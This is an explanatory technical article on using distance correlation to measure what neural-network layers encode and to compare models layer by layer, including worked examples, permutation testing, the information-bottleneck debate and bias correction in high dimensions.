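# Distance correlation as a measure of what neural network layers hold, and as a way to compare models layer by layer

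## How distance correlation is computed on a layer's activations

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of paired vectors depend on each other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the two sets may contain vectors of different dimensions. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it as a general-purpose test of statistical independence. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to measure how strongly a layer's activations depend on the network's input, the correct output, or another layer's activations. Several of them interpret the result as information that the layer has kept or lost. Whether "information" is the right word depends on what the calculation is sensitive to.

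### Layers, activations and three comparisons

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a vector and outputs another, whose entries are the layer's activations. The number of activations is the layer's width. To study a layer, a researcher runs a fixed set of n inputs through the network and records the layer's output vector for each one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the measures in use, defines the layer's representation as the matrix of these vectors, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

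A comparison needs a second matrix with the same n rows, which can hold the inputs, the target outputs, or the activations of another layer in the same network or a different one. In *A Distance Correlation-Based Approach to Characterize the Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Salazar and Banerjee (2023) describe NoPeek, a training method that weakens the dependence between a layer and the raw input so that the layer leaks less sensitive data. Their own main comparison is with the target outputs. They trained recurrent networks, which read a time series one step at a time, and compared the activations at each step with the true next value of the series. Zhen, Meng and colleagues study comparisons between layers in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*.

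When the target is a category, such as "cat" or "lorry", it must first be turned into a vector, usually one with a 1 in the position of the right class and 0 everywhere else. The target vectors of two inputs are then at distance 0 if the inputs share a class and √2 if they don't. A layer scores high against this target if it places members of a class close together and keeps the classes about equally far apart.

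Pearson's correlation coefficient compares two lists of single numbers, so it cannot be applied to a whole layer at once. In Salazar and Banerjee's main experiments, a layer has 64 activations and the target is one number, which gives one Pearson coefficient per neuron and none for the layer. Comparing two layers of widths 64 and 128 would give 8,192 coefficients, and any average of them would depend on how the network happens to spread a feature over its neurons.

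Pearson's coefficient also measures only linear dependence, as Székely and Rizzo stress in *Brownian distance covariance* (2009). If y rises with x over one half of the range and falls over the other, the two trends can cancel and give a coefficient of zero. *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010), an editor's note, shows scatter plots of clearly dependent variables for which Pearson's coefficient is essentially zero but distance correlation detects the dependence. This limitation matters for neural networks because most layers apply a nonlinear function.

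### The calculation

Distance correlation avoids both problems by comparing the distances between inputs. Two layers of different widths have no coordinates in common, but each has a distance between input 5 and input 9. Distance correlation tests whether pairs of inputs that are far apart in one layer are also far apart in the other.

Let $x_k$ be the vector for input $k$ on one side and $y_k$ the vector for the same input on the other. Székely and colleagues begin with the Euclidean distance between every pair of inputs, on each side separately:

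$$a_{kl}=\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert,\qquad b_{kl}=\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert .$$

This produces two n × n tables, whatever the widths were. The next step is double centring. From each entry of a table, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table:

$$A_{kl}=a_{kl}-\bar a_{k\cdot}-\bar a_{\cdot l}+\bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$$

and likewise for $B_{kl}$. Every row and column of the new tables sums to zero. An unusual input lies far from everything, so its whole row of distances is large, and centring takes that out. A positive entry now means that two inputs lie farther apart than their general remoteness would predict, and a negative entry means that they lie closer. Without this step the products that follow would come out positive even for unrelated data, because distances are never negative.

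The squared distance covariance is the average product of matching entries:

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(x,y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}.$$

The same formula with one table on both sides gives the squared distance variance, $\mathrm{dVar}^2(x)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum A_{kl}^2$. Dividing puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dVar}^2(x)\,\mathrm{dVar}^2(y)}}.$$

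Distance correlation, R, is the square root of this. R is defined as 0 if either distance variance is zero. A distance variance is zero only when all n vectors on that side are identical, as when a dead layer outputs the same vector for every input.

Papers differ on whether distance correlation includes the last square root. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026), which studies distance correlation alongside its better-known relative CKA (centred kernel alignment), uses the name for the ratio without the root, which is R². So does *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compares the internal vectors of models trained on scientific data. An R of 0.5 is an R² of 0.25, so readers comparing scores from two papers have to check which one each paper reports.

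### A worked example

For three inputs with x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = x² = (1, 0, 1), x determines y. Pearson's coefficient is still 0, because y falls from 1 to 0 and then rises by the same amount.

The distance tables are

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\1&0&1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row means of a are 1, 2/3 and 1, and its overall mean is 8/9. For b the row means are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the overall mean is 4/9. The top-left entry of A is therefore 0 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = −10/9. The other entries follow in the same way:

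$$A=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-10&2&8\\2&-4&2\\8&2&-10\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-2&4&-2\\4&-8&4\\-2&4&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Leave the factors of 1/9 aside, since they cancel in the ratio, as does the 1/n². The products of matching entries add up to 12 in the first row, 48 in the second and 12 in the third, which makes 72. The squares of the entries of A add up to 360 and those of B to 144. So

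$$R^2=\frac{72}{\sqrt{360\times144}}\approx0.316,\qquad R\approx0.56.$$

Distance correlation detects a dependence here that Pearson's coefficient does not, but R is only 0.56 even though y is an exact function of x. The example illustrates the arithmetic, and three points are too few for R to count as evidence.

Székely and colleagues prove that when each side is a single number, using squared distances instead of plain ones gives the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient. With squared distances, the example gives 0 again. Distances raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2 can still be used to detect nonlinear dependence, and the standard choice is a power of 1.

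### What the values mean

As n grows, the sample value approaches the population value, R. If the average lengths of the vectors are finite, R is 0 if and only if the two sides are independent. Pearson's coefficient can be 0 even for variables that depend on each other.

It is not obvious why an average of products of distances should catch every form of dependence. The reason lies in where Székely and colleagues started. Every probability distribution has a characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform that determines the distribution completely. Two random vectors X and Y are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function $f_{X,Y}$ equals the product $f_X f_Y$. The population distance covariance adds up the squared gap between the two over all frequencies t and s:

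$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{c_pc_q}\int\frac{|f_{X,Y}(t,s)-f_X(t)f_Y(s)|^2}{|t|^{1+p}\,|s|^{1+q}}\,dt\,ds,$$

where p and q are the two widths and $c_p$ and $c_q$ are constants. The weight is positive everywhere, so the total can vanish only if the gap does. Székely and colleagues then show that putting the sample's own characteristic functions into this integral gives exactly the average of $A_{kl}B_{kl}$. The tables of distances are a cheap way to evaluate the integral.

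Even for unrelated data, the R computed from a sample almost never equals 0, and it tends to be higher when the vectors have more dimensions. Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Rejoinder*, therefore offer a bias-corrected estimate.

The sample R equals 1 only if one set of vectors is a copy of the other up to a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a single change of scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter* describes the condition more loosely, saying that as the score approaches 1, one embedding becomes a monotonic function of the other. That is wrong as a description of R = 1, because a monotonic relationship is not enough. For example, x = (0, 1, 2) and y = x² = (0, 1, 4) always rise together, but their R is about 0.97. When a layer is compared with class labels, R would equal 1 only if every class collapsed to a single point and all those points were equally far apart.

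The case where X and Y are single numbers with a joint normal distribution gives a benchmark for values of R between 0 and 1. In that case, R depends only on Pearson's coefficient ρ and lies between about 0.89 times |ρ| and |ρ|. For example, when ρ is 0.5, Székely and colleagues' formula gives an R of about 0.45 and an R² of about 0.21. No such conversion holds for layer activations in general, but the benchmark gives some sense of the scale and shows how much smaller R² can look than R.

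The transformations that leave R unchanged are the ones in the condition for R = 1. A researcher may shift all the vectors on one side by a constant, rotate or reflect them, or multiply them all by one nonzero number, and may do this to each side separately. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, which is convenient, since the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. (The overview table in Klabunde and colleagues' survey marks distance correlation as sensitive to uniform rescaling. The algebra contradicts it: if all distances on one side double, the top and the bottom of the ratio both double.)

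Rescaling individual neurons can change R. If one neuron's activations are multiplied by 1,000, that neuron will dominate every distance, and R for the layer will effectively be R for that neuron. Analysts who standardise each neuron before computing distances will therefore get a different value from those who don't, though neither is wrong. Székely and colleagues define a version that is unaffected by all such linear recoding, in which the data are first multiplied by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. This requires an invertible covariance matrix, and therefore more inputs than neurons, but wide layers often have too many neurons to meet that requirement.

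### Running it on a real network

Row k of both matrices must come from the same input. Data loaders often shuffle by default, which causes no error message but gives a plausible, lowish score that has nothing to do with the network. Random elements such as dropout and image augmentation should be off for the same reason. The matrix's orientation should also be checked, because Salazar and Banerjee store inputs as columns, and software that takes rows as inputs would then measure distances between neurons.

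Many layers don't output a flat vector. In image networks, a convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Klabunde and colleagues note that one can flatten this output into one long vector, which has 200,704 entries for 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid. One can instead pool the output by averaging each channel over the grid, which leaves 64 numbers. The two methods can give quite different scores. Flattened activations place two pictures of the same dog far apart if the dog has moved across the frame, whereas pooled activations mostly ignore the move. Language models require the same choice for word positions, and it is harder there because texts differ in length. A reported R means little unless the paper also specifies which method was used.

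Time and memory both grow with the square of the number of inputs. For n inputs at width p, Zhen and colleagues put time on the order of n²p and memory on the order of n². At eight bytes per entry, a distance table takes 800 megabytes for 10,000 inputs and 20 gigabytes for 50,000. Width matters less because it affects only the first step, computing the distances.

Zhen and colleagues wanted to use distance correlation during training, as a penalty that pushes two networks towards different features, so they could not afford full tables. They compute it on each minibatch, the small group of examples that a network processes at one time, and average over minibatches. In one of their image experiments a minibatch held 128 examples, so each table had 16,384 entries. The price is that two inputs in different minibatches never meet. Every term in the average is also a small-sample estimate with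 its own upward bias, and averaging reduces the noise without touching the bias. For analysis after training, one random subset of a few thousand inputs is often the simpler option. (Zhen and colleagues also use a partial version, which they take from earlier statistical work and which removes the contribution of a third set of vectors.)

### The permutation test

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a similarity score between two representations is uninterpretable without a baseline. A permutation test supplies one from the data at hand. Keep the rows on one side fixed, shuffle the rows on the other, and compute the score again. The shuffle destroys the pairing between the two sides and leaves everything else about them as it was, including the widths, the sample size and the spread of the vectors. Repeating it K times shows what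 scores arise when there is no relationship. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing}}{K+1}.$$

With 199 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

The permutation test takes less computation than it might seem, because shuffling the inputs only rearranges the rows and columns of a centred table. The distances do not have to be recomputed, and the distance variances do not change. Székely and Rizzo report that reusing computations in this way, along with other savings that the simple formula allows, cut the running time of their permutation tests by 94 to 98 per cent. A few hundred shuffles are enough for a rough result: Székely and colleagues used 400 for samples of 25 and 250 for samples of 100. They ran 10,000 tests per setting on unrelated five-dimensional data, at a level that should give false alarms 10 per cent of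 the time, and the observed rate was between 9.6 and 10.7 per cent. On the most heavy-tailed data, a classical test that assumes normal distributions gave false alarms 24 to 31 per cent of the time.

In the three-point example, R is 0.56 for the true pairing, which has the zero in y in the middle, and 0.89 if shuffling moves the zero to either end. Every possible pairing therefore scores at least as high as the true one, so the p-value is 1 and the 0.56 is no evidence of dependence. Copying each point a hundred times, to make 300 inputs, leaves R at exactly 0.56 because every average in the formula stays the same. But shuffled pairings of the 300 inputs mostly score below 0.1, so the same R is now very strong evidence of dependence.

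A layer's activations are a fixed function of the input, so the two are dependent unless the layer is dead. A small p-value for layer against input therefore shows only that the sample was large enough to detect this dependence. The test is more useful for a layer against its target, because those two could be independent. The test also assumes that all pairings of rows are equally likely under independence, which fails when neighbouring rows resemble each other. Salazar and Banerjee cut their inputs from one long series with a sliding window, so consecutive inputs overlap almost entirely, and naively shuffling them could make chance agreement look significant.

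Searching over layers for the best match can also mislead. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 50-layer one gives 600 pairs, and the highest of 600 scores will look impressive even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled inputs. They keep the highest of the 600 scores from each shuffle and compare the real maximum with those maxima.

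## Whether distance correlation measures information

Salazar and Banerjee call distance correlation a "proximal metric" for the information stored in a layer. They credit Zhen and colleagues with the same reading, that a higher value means the layer stores more. The exact measure in information theory is mutual information, which behaves quite differently from R as data pass through a network.

### Mutual information in a stack of layers

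The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For variables that take a finite number of values, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it as

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)-H(X|Y).$$

Here H(X), the entropy, is the uncertainty about X before observing Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. A label that takes two values equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. A layer shares 1 bit with that label if its activations determine the label, and 0 bits if they are independent of it.

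Mutual information and R are both zero exactly when the two variables are independent. For two jointly normal numbers with correlation ρ, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. This rises with |ρ|, as R does, so both measures rank such pairs in the same order.

Mutual information stays the same when an invertible function is applied to either variable, meaning a function that never sends two different vectors to the same place. Such a function may bend, stretch or scramble the vectors. Distance correlation stays the same only if the function shifts, rotates or reflects the vectors, or scales them all by the same factor.

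Functions that aren't invertible can destroy information, and no function can create it. This is the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the label and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be two successive layers, so that the network computes $T_2$ from $T_1$ alone. One can split the information that both layers together hold about Y in two ways:

$$I(Y;T_1,T_2)=I(Y;T_1)+I(Y;T_2|T_1)=I(Y;T_2)+I(Y;T_1|T_2).$$

The term $I(Y;T_2|T_1)$ is what the second layer adds for someone who already knows the first, and that is zero. The term $I(Y;T_1|T_2)$ can't be negative. So $I(Y;T_1)\ge I(Y;T_2)$. Repeating the argument along a network of k layers gives the two chains that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rely on:

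$$I(X;Y)\ge I(T_1;Y)\ge\dots\ge I(T_k;Y),$$
$$H(X)\ge I(X;T_1)\ge\dots\ge I(X;T_k).$$

A layer near the output of an image classifier therefore holds at most as much information about the class as the raw pixels do. Depth and training can put that information in a form that the final layer can use. If R against the label rises from one layer to the next, the later layer still cannot hold more information about the label than the earlier one.

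The argument applies only if each layer depends only on the previous one. Recurrent networks don't meet that condition from step to step, because each step also reads a new value of the series. Information about the target can therefore grow along the sequence, which matters for Salazar and Banerjee's measurements.

### The information-plane experiments

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried to measure both chains during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits. A rule gave each input a yes-or-no label, and the input carried 0.99 bits of information about the label. The small network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, and almost all of them used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

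To get probabilities, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's activation fell into. Two inputs counted as indistinguishable at a layer if every neuron's activation there fell into the same bin for both. They then plotted each layer as a point on what they called the information plane, with the layer's information about the input on one axis and its information about the label on the other. They followed these points over about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) for 50 randomly initialized networks.

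The layers' information about the label rose for a few hundred epochs, and then their information about the input fell for the rest of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this long second stage the compression phase. They attributed it to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data, and they believed that compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

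In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divided the range of activations into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and with two other methods of estimating information.

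The rest of the theory also failed in their tests. Tanh networks compressed just as much when Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness from training by computing every update from the full training set. Compression also did not track performance on new data, since tanh networks trained on only 30 per cent of the data compressed substantially while they overfitted.

Saxe and colleagues attribute the compression to the binning. Weights tend to grow during training, and large weights push the outputs of tanh neurons towards −1 or 1. A neuron whose outputs are all close to −1 or 1 fills only two of its 30 bins, so it is counted as carrying about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more bins as the weights grow. But the tanh outputs in an end bin still differ, perhaps in the fourth decimal place, and the next layer receives those differences. When Saxe and colleagues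 spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input, which makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, and for almost all possible weights, different inputs always produce different activations, even in a layer narrower than the one before. Each layer therefore identifies the input exactly, so its information about the input equals H(X), here 12 bits, at every depth and epoch. Each layer also holds all the information about the label that the input held, whether or not the network has been trained.

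If the inputs vary continuously, the true mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is infinite. Cheong's master's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry* (2025), gives a short proof. If knowing the input narrows an activation to a small interval of width w, the information gained includes a term −log w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. In a network without noise, the input determines the activation exactly, so w shrinks to zero. To get a finite number that changes during training, an analyst has to add noise or bins that the network doesn't have.

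*Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2021) quotes a response to Saxe and colleagues that accused them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. Better estimation doesn't settle the dispute, though. For networks with no nonlinear functions, Saxe and colleagues could calculate the mutual information exactly once they had assumed a noise level, which no estimator can supply, and they saw no compression there either.

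Later results are mixed, as one would expect if the assumptions matter this much. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't level off, though the amount varied widely between random initializations. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, using a method that required noisy layers and reduced each layer's output to four dimensions before estimating information.

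Adding noise or binning also removes the two properties that made mutual information attractive. Saxe and colleagues point out that the data-processing inequality no longer applies to the estimates, because the noise an analyst adds to one layer is not passed on to the next. The estimates also stop being invariant to rescaling. Saxe and colleagues describe a network with two weights in sequence, where dividing the first weight by some number and multiplying the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged but changes the estimated information in the layer between them.

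### Measures with a closed formula

Even after a researcher accepts a noise level, estimating mutual information can take a very large number of samples. Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise into the network itself, so that the mutual information was finite and meaningful, and built an estimator with guaranteed accuracy. For the small network above, their theorem guarantees an error within a tenth of the plotted range with 4 billion samples, though they found that 4 million were enough in practice. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and this network's layers had at most 12 neurons.

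Training makes the problem worse, since a quantity in the training objective has to be recomputed at every update. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, wanted each layer to depend strongly on the label and weakly on the input, which is the aim of the information-bottleneck theory that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby were testing. They replaced both mutual-information terms with HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. HSIC resembles distance covariance but starts from tables of similarities. The similarity of two vectors is typically

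$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula needs no estimate of any probability distribution. Ma and colleagues are candid about the price: HSIC has no interpretation in bits, and the choice of σ emphasises relationships at some scales more than others. They describe distance correlation as an alternate formulation of HSIC.

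*NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses distance correlation as its training penalty for similar reasons. A recent estimator of mutual information would have needed three nested loops of optimisation, whereas distance correlation has a differentiable closed formula with no σ to tune. Salazar and Banerjee also chose it because mutual information is hard to estimate. They cite McAllester and Stratos's result that any reliable lower bound on mutual information needs an exponential number of samples unless one knows something about the distribution.

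These are good practical reasons to want a substitute for mutual information, but they don't show that R rises and falls with it. Although R has no tuning parameter, the analyst still makes a choice about the relative scale of the neurons, which affects R much as bin width affects a binned estimate. R does better in Saxe and colleagues' two-weight network because rescaling the whole layer doesn't change it. But R can change when one signal in the layer grows and another doesn't.

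### A layer with one stretched coordinate

In this example, which does not come from a published study, the input consists of two independent signs, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is u, and a layer with two neurons outputs (u, cv), where c is a positive number. For any c, the layer holds 1 bit about the label, because its first neuron equals the label, and 2 bits about the input, because its output determines both u and v.

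Pick any of the four points and list its distances to itself, to the point where only v differs, to the point where only u differs, and to the point where both differ. Writing s for $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, the distances are

$$\text{layer: }0,\;2c,\;2,\;2s\qquad\qquad\text{label: }0,\;0,\;2,\;2.$$

Every row of each table contains the same four numbers, so all row means, all column means and the overall mean coincide. They equal $m=(1+c+s)/2$ for the layer and 1 for the label. Double centring then just subtracts that mean once:

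$$A:\;-m,\;2c-m,\;2-m,\;2s-m\qquad\qquad B:\;-1,\;-1,\;1,\;1.$$

Averaging the products and the squares gives

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=\frac{1+s-c}{2},\qquad \mathrm{dVar}^2(\text{layer})=2s^2-m^2,\qquad \mathrm{dVar}^2(\text{label})=1.$$

For c = 1, s is 1.414 and m is 1.707. The squared distance covariance is 0.707 and the layer's squared distance variance is 1.086. R² is therefore 0.707/√1.086 ≈ 0.679, and R is 0.82. The same substitution gives R for other values of c. The table also includes R between the layer and the input (u, v).

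| c | dCov² with label | dVar² of layer | R with label | R with input | Information about label | Information about input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.707 | 1.086 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.525 | 91.2 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Sampling error plays no part in these numbers, because the four points are the entire distribution.

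Now suppose that the three cases are successive layers of one network. The first outputs (u, v), the second multiplies v by 10, and the third divides it by 100. No information about the label is lost, but R with the label goes from 0.82 to 0.23 to 0.999. If R measured information, the second layer would have lost most of the information about the label and the third would have recovered it, which the data-processing inequality rules out. As c grows, R approaches 0, with R² approaching 1/(2c), while the layer still holds the full bit of information about the label.

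R can even move in the opposite direction to information. Suppose the layer with c = 10 feeds a single noisy neuron that outputs u but gets the sign wrong one time in ten. The information shared with the label falls from 1 bit in the layer to 0.53 bits in the neuron, while R with the label rises from 0.23 to 0.8.

Standardising each neuron first sets c back to 1 here, but only because each signal has a neuron to itself. If the layer outputs u + cv and u − cv instead, both neurons have the same variance, so standardising rescales them by the same factor and R for c = 10 is still 0.23. The version of distance correlation by Székely and colleagues that ignores linear recoding would undo this stretch, but layers with nonlinear functions can recode their inputs in ways that no linear correction undoes.

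### Information present and information prominent

At c = 10 the label is fully present in the layer but accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance, compared with about 99 per cent at c = 0.1. R rises with that share, and there is a decent case for caring about the share.

The case starts with how the size of a signal affects later computation. Suppose a classifier gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour among the other three. At c = 0.1, the nearest neighbour differs only in v, so it has the right label. At c = 10, the nearest neighbour differs only in u, so the classifier is always wrong. Many networks also rescale each activation vector to a fixed length. If that length is √2, the label signal has size 1 when c = 1 and 0.14 when c = 10, so the next layer needs weights about seven times larger for the same effect. Large signals also tend to be learned sooner, because gradient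 descent updates each weight in proportion to the activation that feeds it.

Mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations, and Cheong argues that this can be a defect. Encrypting a text is invertible, so it preserves mutual information, but in practice nobody can extract anything without the key. If a layer scrambled its input in this way, a low R would be more helpful than the unchanged mutual information. Cheong also suggests that if the signs of a fixed set of neurons were flipped, a linear classifier could probably no longer separate the classes. This example is less convincing, because although the existing classifier would fail, one with the matching weights flipped would do exactly as well as before. R correctly stays the same in this case, since flipping signs is a reflection and preserves every distance.

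The best evidence for a geometric measure comes from the information-plane dispute. Goldfeld and colleagues found that in their noisy networks, mutual information with the input fell when activations for inputs of the same class clustered so tightly that the noise made them indistinguishable. They showed that the binned estimates in the earlier experiments tracked the same clustering, so those estimates reflected a real geometric change that had been mislabeled as a change in mutual information.

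They also examined a more ordinary network, a convolutional MNIST classifier with no noise at test time. Even with only two bins per neuron, the binned measure stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training, because nearly all of the 10,000 test images still produced different patterns. The distances between images did change in the two fully connected layers, where distances within a class had separated from distances between classes after a single epoch. In the two convolutional layers, the two sets of distances overlapped about as much as they did for the raw pixels. Goldfeld and colleagues didn't compute distance correlation, but R against class labels depends on exactly these distances, so it would probably be higher in the later layers, reflecting an effect of training that barely changed the binned measure.

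A network can, however, classify well without tight clusters. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights of the small tanh network so that its neurons mostly stopped saturating, the clusters disappeared, and accuracy on new data was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without the constraint. A classifier can also use label information that isn't prominent in a layer. In the stretched layer, a linear classifier that puts all its weight on the first neuron predicts the label without error at every value of c, including the one where R is 0.23. Definitions of usable information account for this by specifying the kind of classifier that must extract the information, while the definition of R doesn't specify one.

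If R between layer and label rises from one layer of a feedforward network to the next, the rise must come from a change in geometry, because the data-processing inequality rules out a gain in information. A fall could mean that the layer has discarded the signal or that other variation in the layer has grown relative to it, and R alone can't distinguish the two.

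## Wide layers, small samples and false similarity

Two unrelated layers can have an R close to 1 when they are wide and compared on few inputs. In *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, Székely and Rizzo (2013) generated pairs of unrelated samples, each with 30 vectors whose coordinates were random numbers between 0 and 1. The standard estimate was 0.43 for vectors with one coordinate, 0.97 for 64 coordinates and 0.9999 for 16,384.

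### Why unrelated layers score near 1

The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per coordinate. As the number of coordinates increases, the sum grows faster than its random variation, so all the distances become nearly equal relative to their size. If each coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1, the average distance between two points is 0.33 with one coordinate and about 41 with 10,000, while the standard deviation is 0.24 in both cases.

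In the limit, every distance in the first layer's table is the same number α, except for the zeros on the diagonal. The row means, column means and overall mean all equal α(n−1)/n, so double centring gives

$$A_{kl}=\frac{\alpha}{n}\ \ (k\neq l),\qquad A_{kk}=-\frac{\alpha(n-1)}{n}.$$

The second layer has some other common distance β, and centring its table gives the same matrix with β in place of α. Therefore

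$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\alpha\beta,\qquad \mathrm{dVar}^2(x)=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\alpha^2,\qquad \mathrm{dVar}^2(y)=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\beta^2,$$

and R² is 1. The two layers agree only in that each input is at distance 0 from itself and equally far from everything else.

Real layers fall short of this limit, and a rough calculation shows by how much. If a layer has p independent units with equal variance, the small differences between distances add about α²/4p to its distance variance. They add nothing, on average, to the distance covariance of two unrelated layers. For widths p and q this gives

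$$R^2\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n}{4p}\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{4q}\right)}}.$$

The table applies this formula to two unrelated layers of equal width.

| Units in each layer | R with 128 inputs | R with 1,000 inputs | R with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

(Székely and Rizzo label their printed scores R in one place and R² in another. At large widths the formula matches those scores only if they carry one square root too many, so R at 64 coordinates was probably nearer 0.95 than 0.97. The trend is the same either way.)

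A permutation test remains valid, because the scores for shuffled inputs are inflated just as much. But R no longer indicates how strong the dependence is, and scores for layers of different widths aren't comparable. R between a fixed layer and successive layers of another network could rise with depth just because the later layers are wider.

Salazar and Banerjee list the limit of 1 among the properties of distance correlation, although the estimate they define is uncorrected. Their main comparison is less prone to false similarity than a comparison of two layers, because the target is a single number. For a layer of 64 units and 1,000 independent inputs, the formula gives an R of about 0.17 with an unrelated target and 0.45 with an unrelated layer of the same width.

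Comparing a wide layer with a narrow target causes a different problem. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017) points out that the population distance correlation is close to 0 when one vector has many dimensions and the other has few. If the target depends on one unit out of thousands, the other units dominate the distances, much as the stretched coordinate did in the four-point example. This isn't a sampling error, so correcting for sample size doesn't fix it.

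### U-centring

The standard remedy for the upward bias, which Székely and Rizzo published in its present form in 2014, replaces double centring with U-centring. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, give the formula as

$$\tilde a_{kl}=a_{kl}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j}a_{kj}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i}a_{il}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\qquad(k\neq l),$$

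with every diagonal entry set to 0. The corrected squared distance covariance is then

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{k\neq l}\tilde a_{kl}\,\tilde b_{kl},$$

and dividing by the corrected distance variances works as before.

If all distances equal α, each row sums to (n−1)α and the whole table to n(n−1)α. An off-diagonal entry becomes

$$\alpha-\frac{2(n-1)\alpha}{n-2}+\frac{n\alpha}{n-2}=\frac{(n-2)-2(n-1)+n}{n-2}\,\alpha=0.$$

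U-centring therefore turns the matrix that produced the false agreement into zeros, and only real differences between distances contribute to the score.

The corrected covariance is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the population value. The ratio is slightly biased because it involves division and square roots. The calculation needs at least four inputs. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) sets the score to 0 for smaller samples, such as the three-point example, and whenever the denominator isn't positive.

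The corrected ratio estimates R², so a value of 0.04 corresponds to an R of 0.2. It can also be negative, because the population value for two independent layers is 0 and an unbiased estimate has to fall on both sides of it. A negative value indicates no detectable dependence. Unlike a negative Pearson coefficient, it doesn't mean that one layer reverses the other. Rounding negative values up to 0 before averaging over layers or random seeds would bring back some of the upward bias.

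The sample size determines how far from 0 a score must be to be evidence of dependence. Székely and Rizzo show that for wide, independent vectors and n inputs, the corrected score has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\nu-1}$, where ν = n(n−3)/2. That is 0.05 for 30 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. In their experiment with 30 vectors, the corrected scores stayed between −0.11 and 0.12 at every width from 1 to 16,384. They also convert the score into a t statistic, which gives a p-value without a permutation test. According to the manual for their software on RDocumentation, the t-test is meant for data whose dimension is close to or larger than the sample size. For narrower data, a permutation test is safer.

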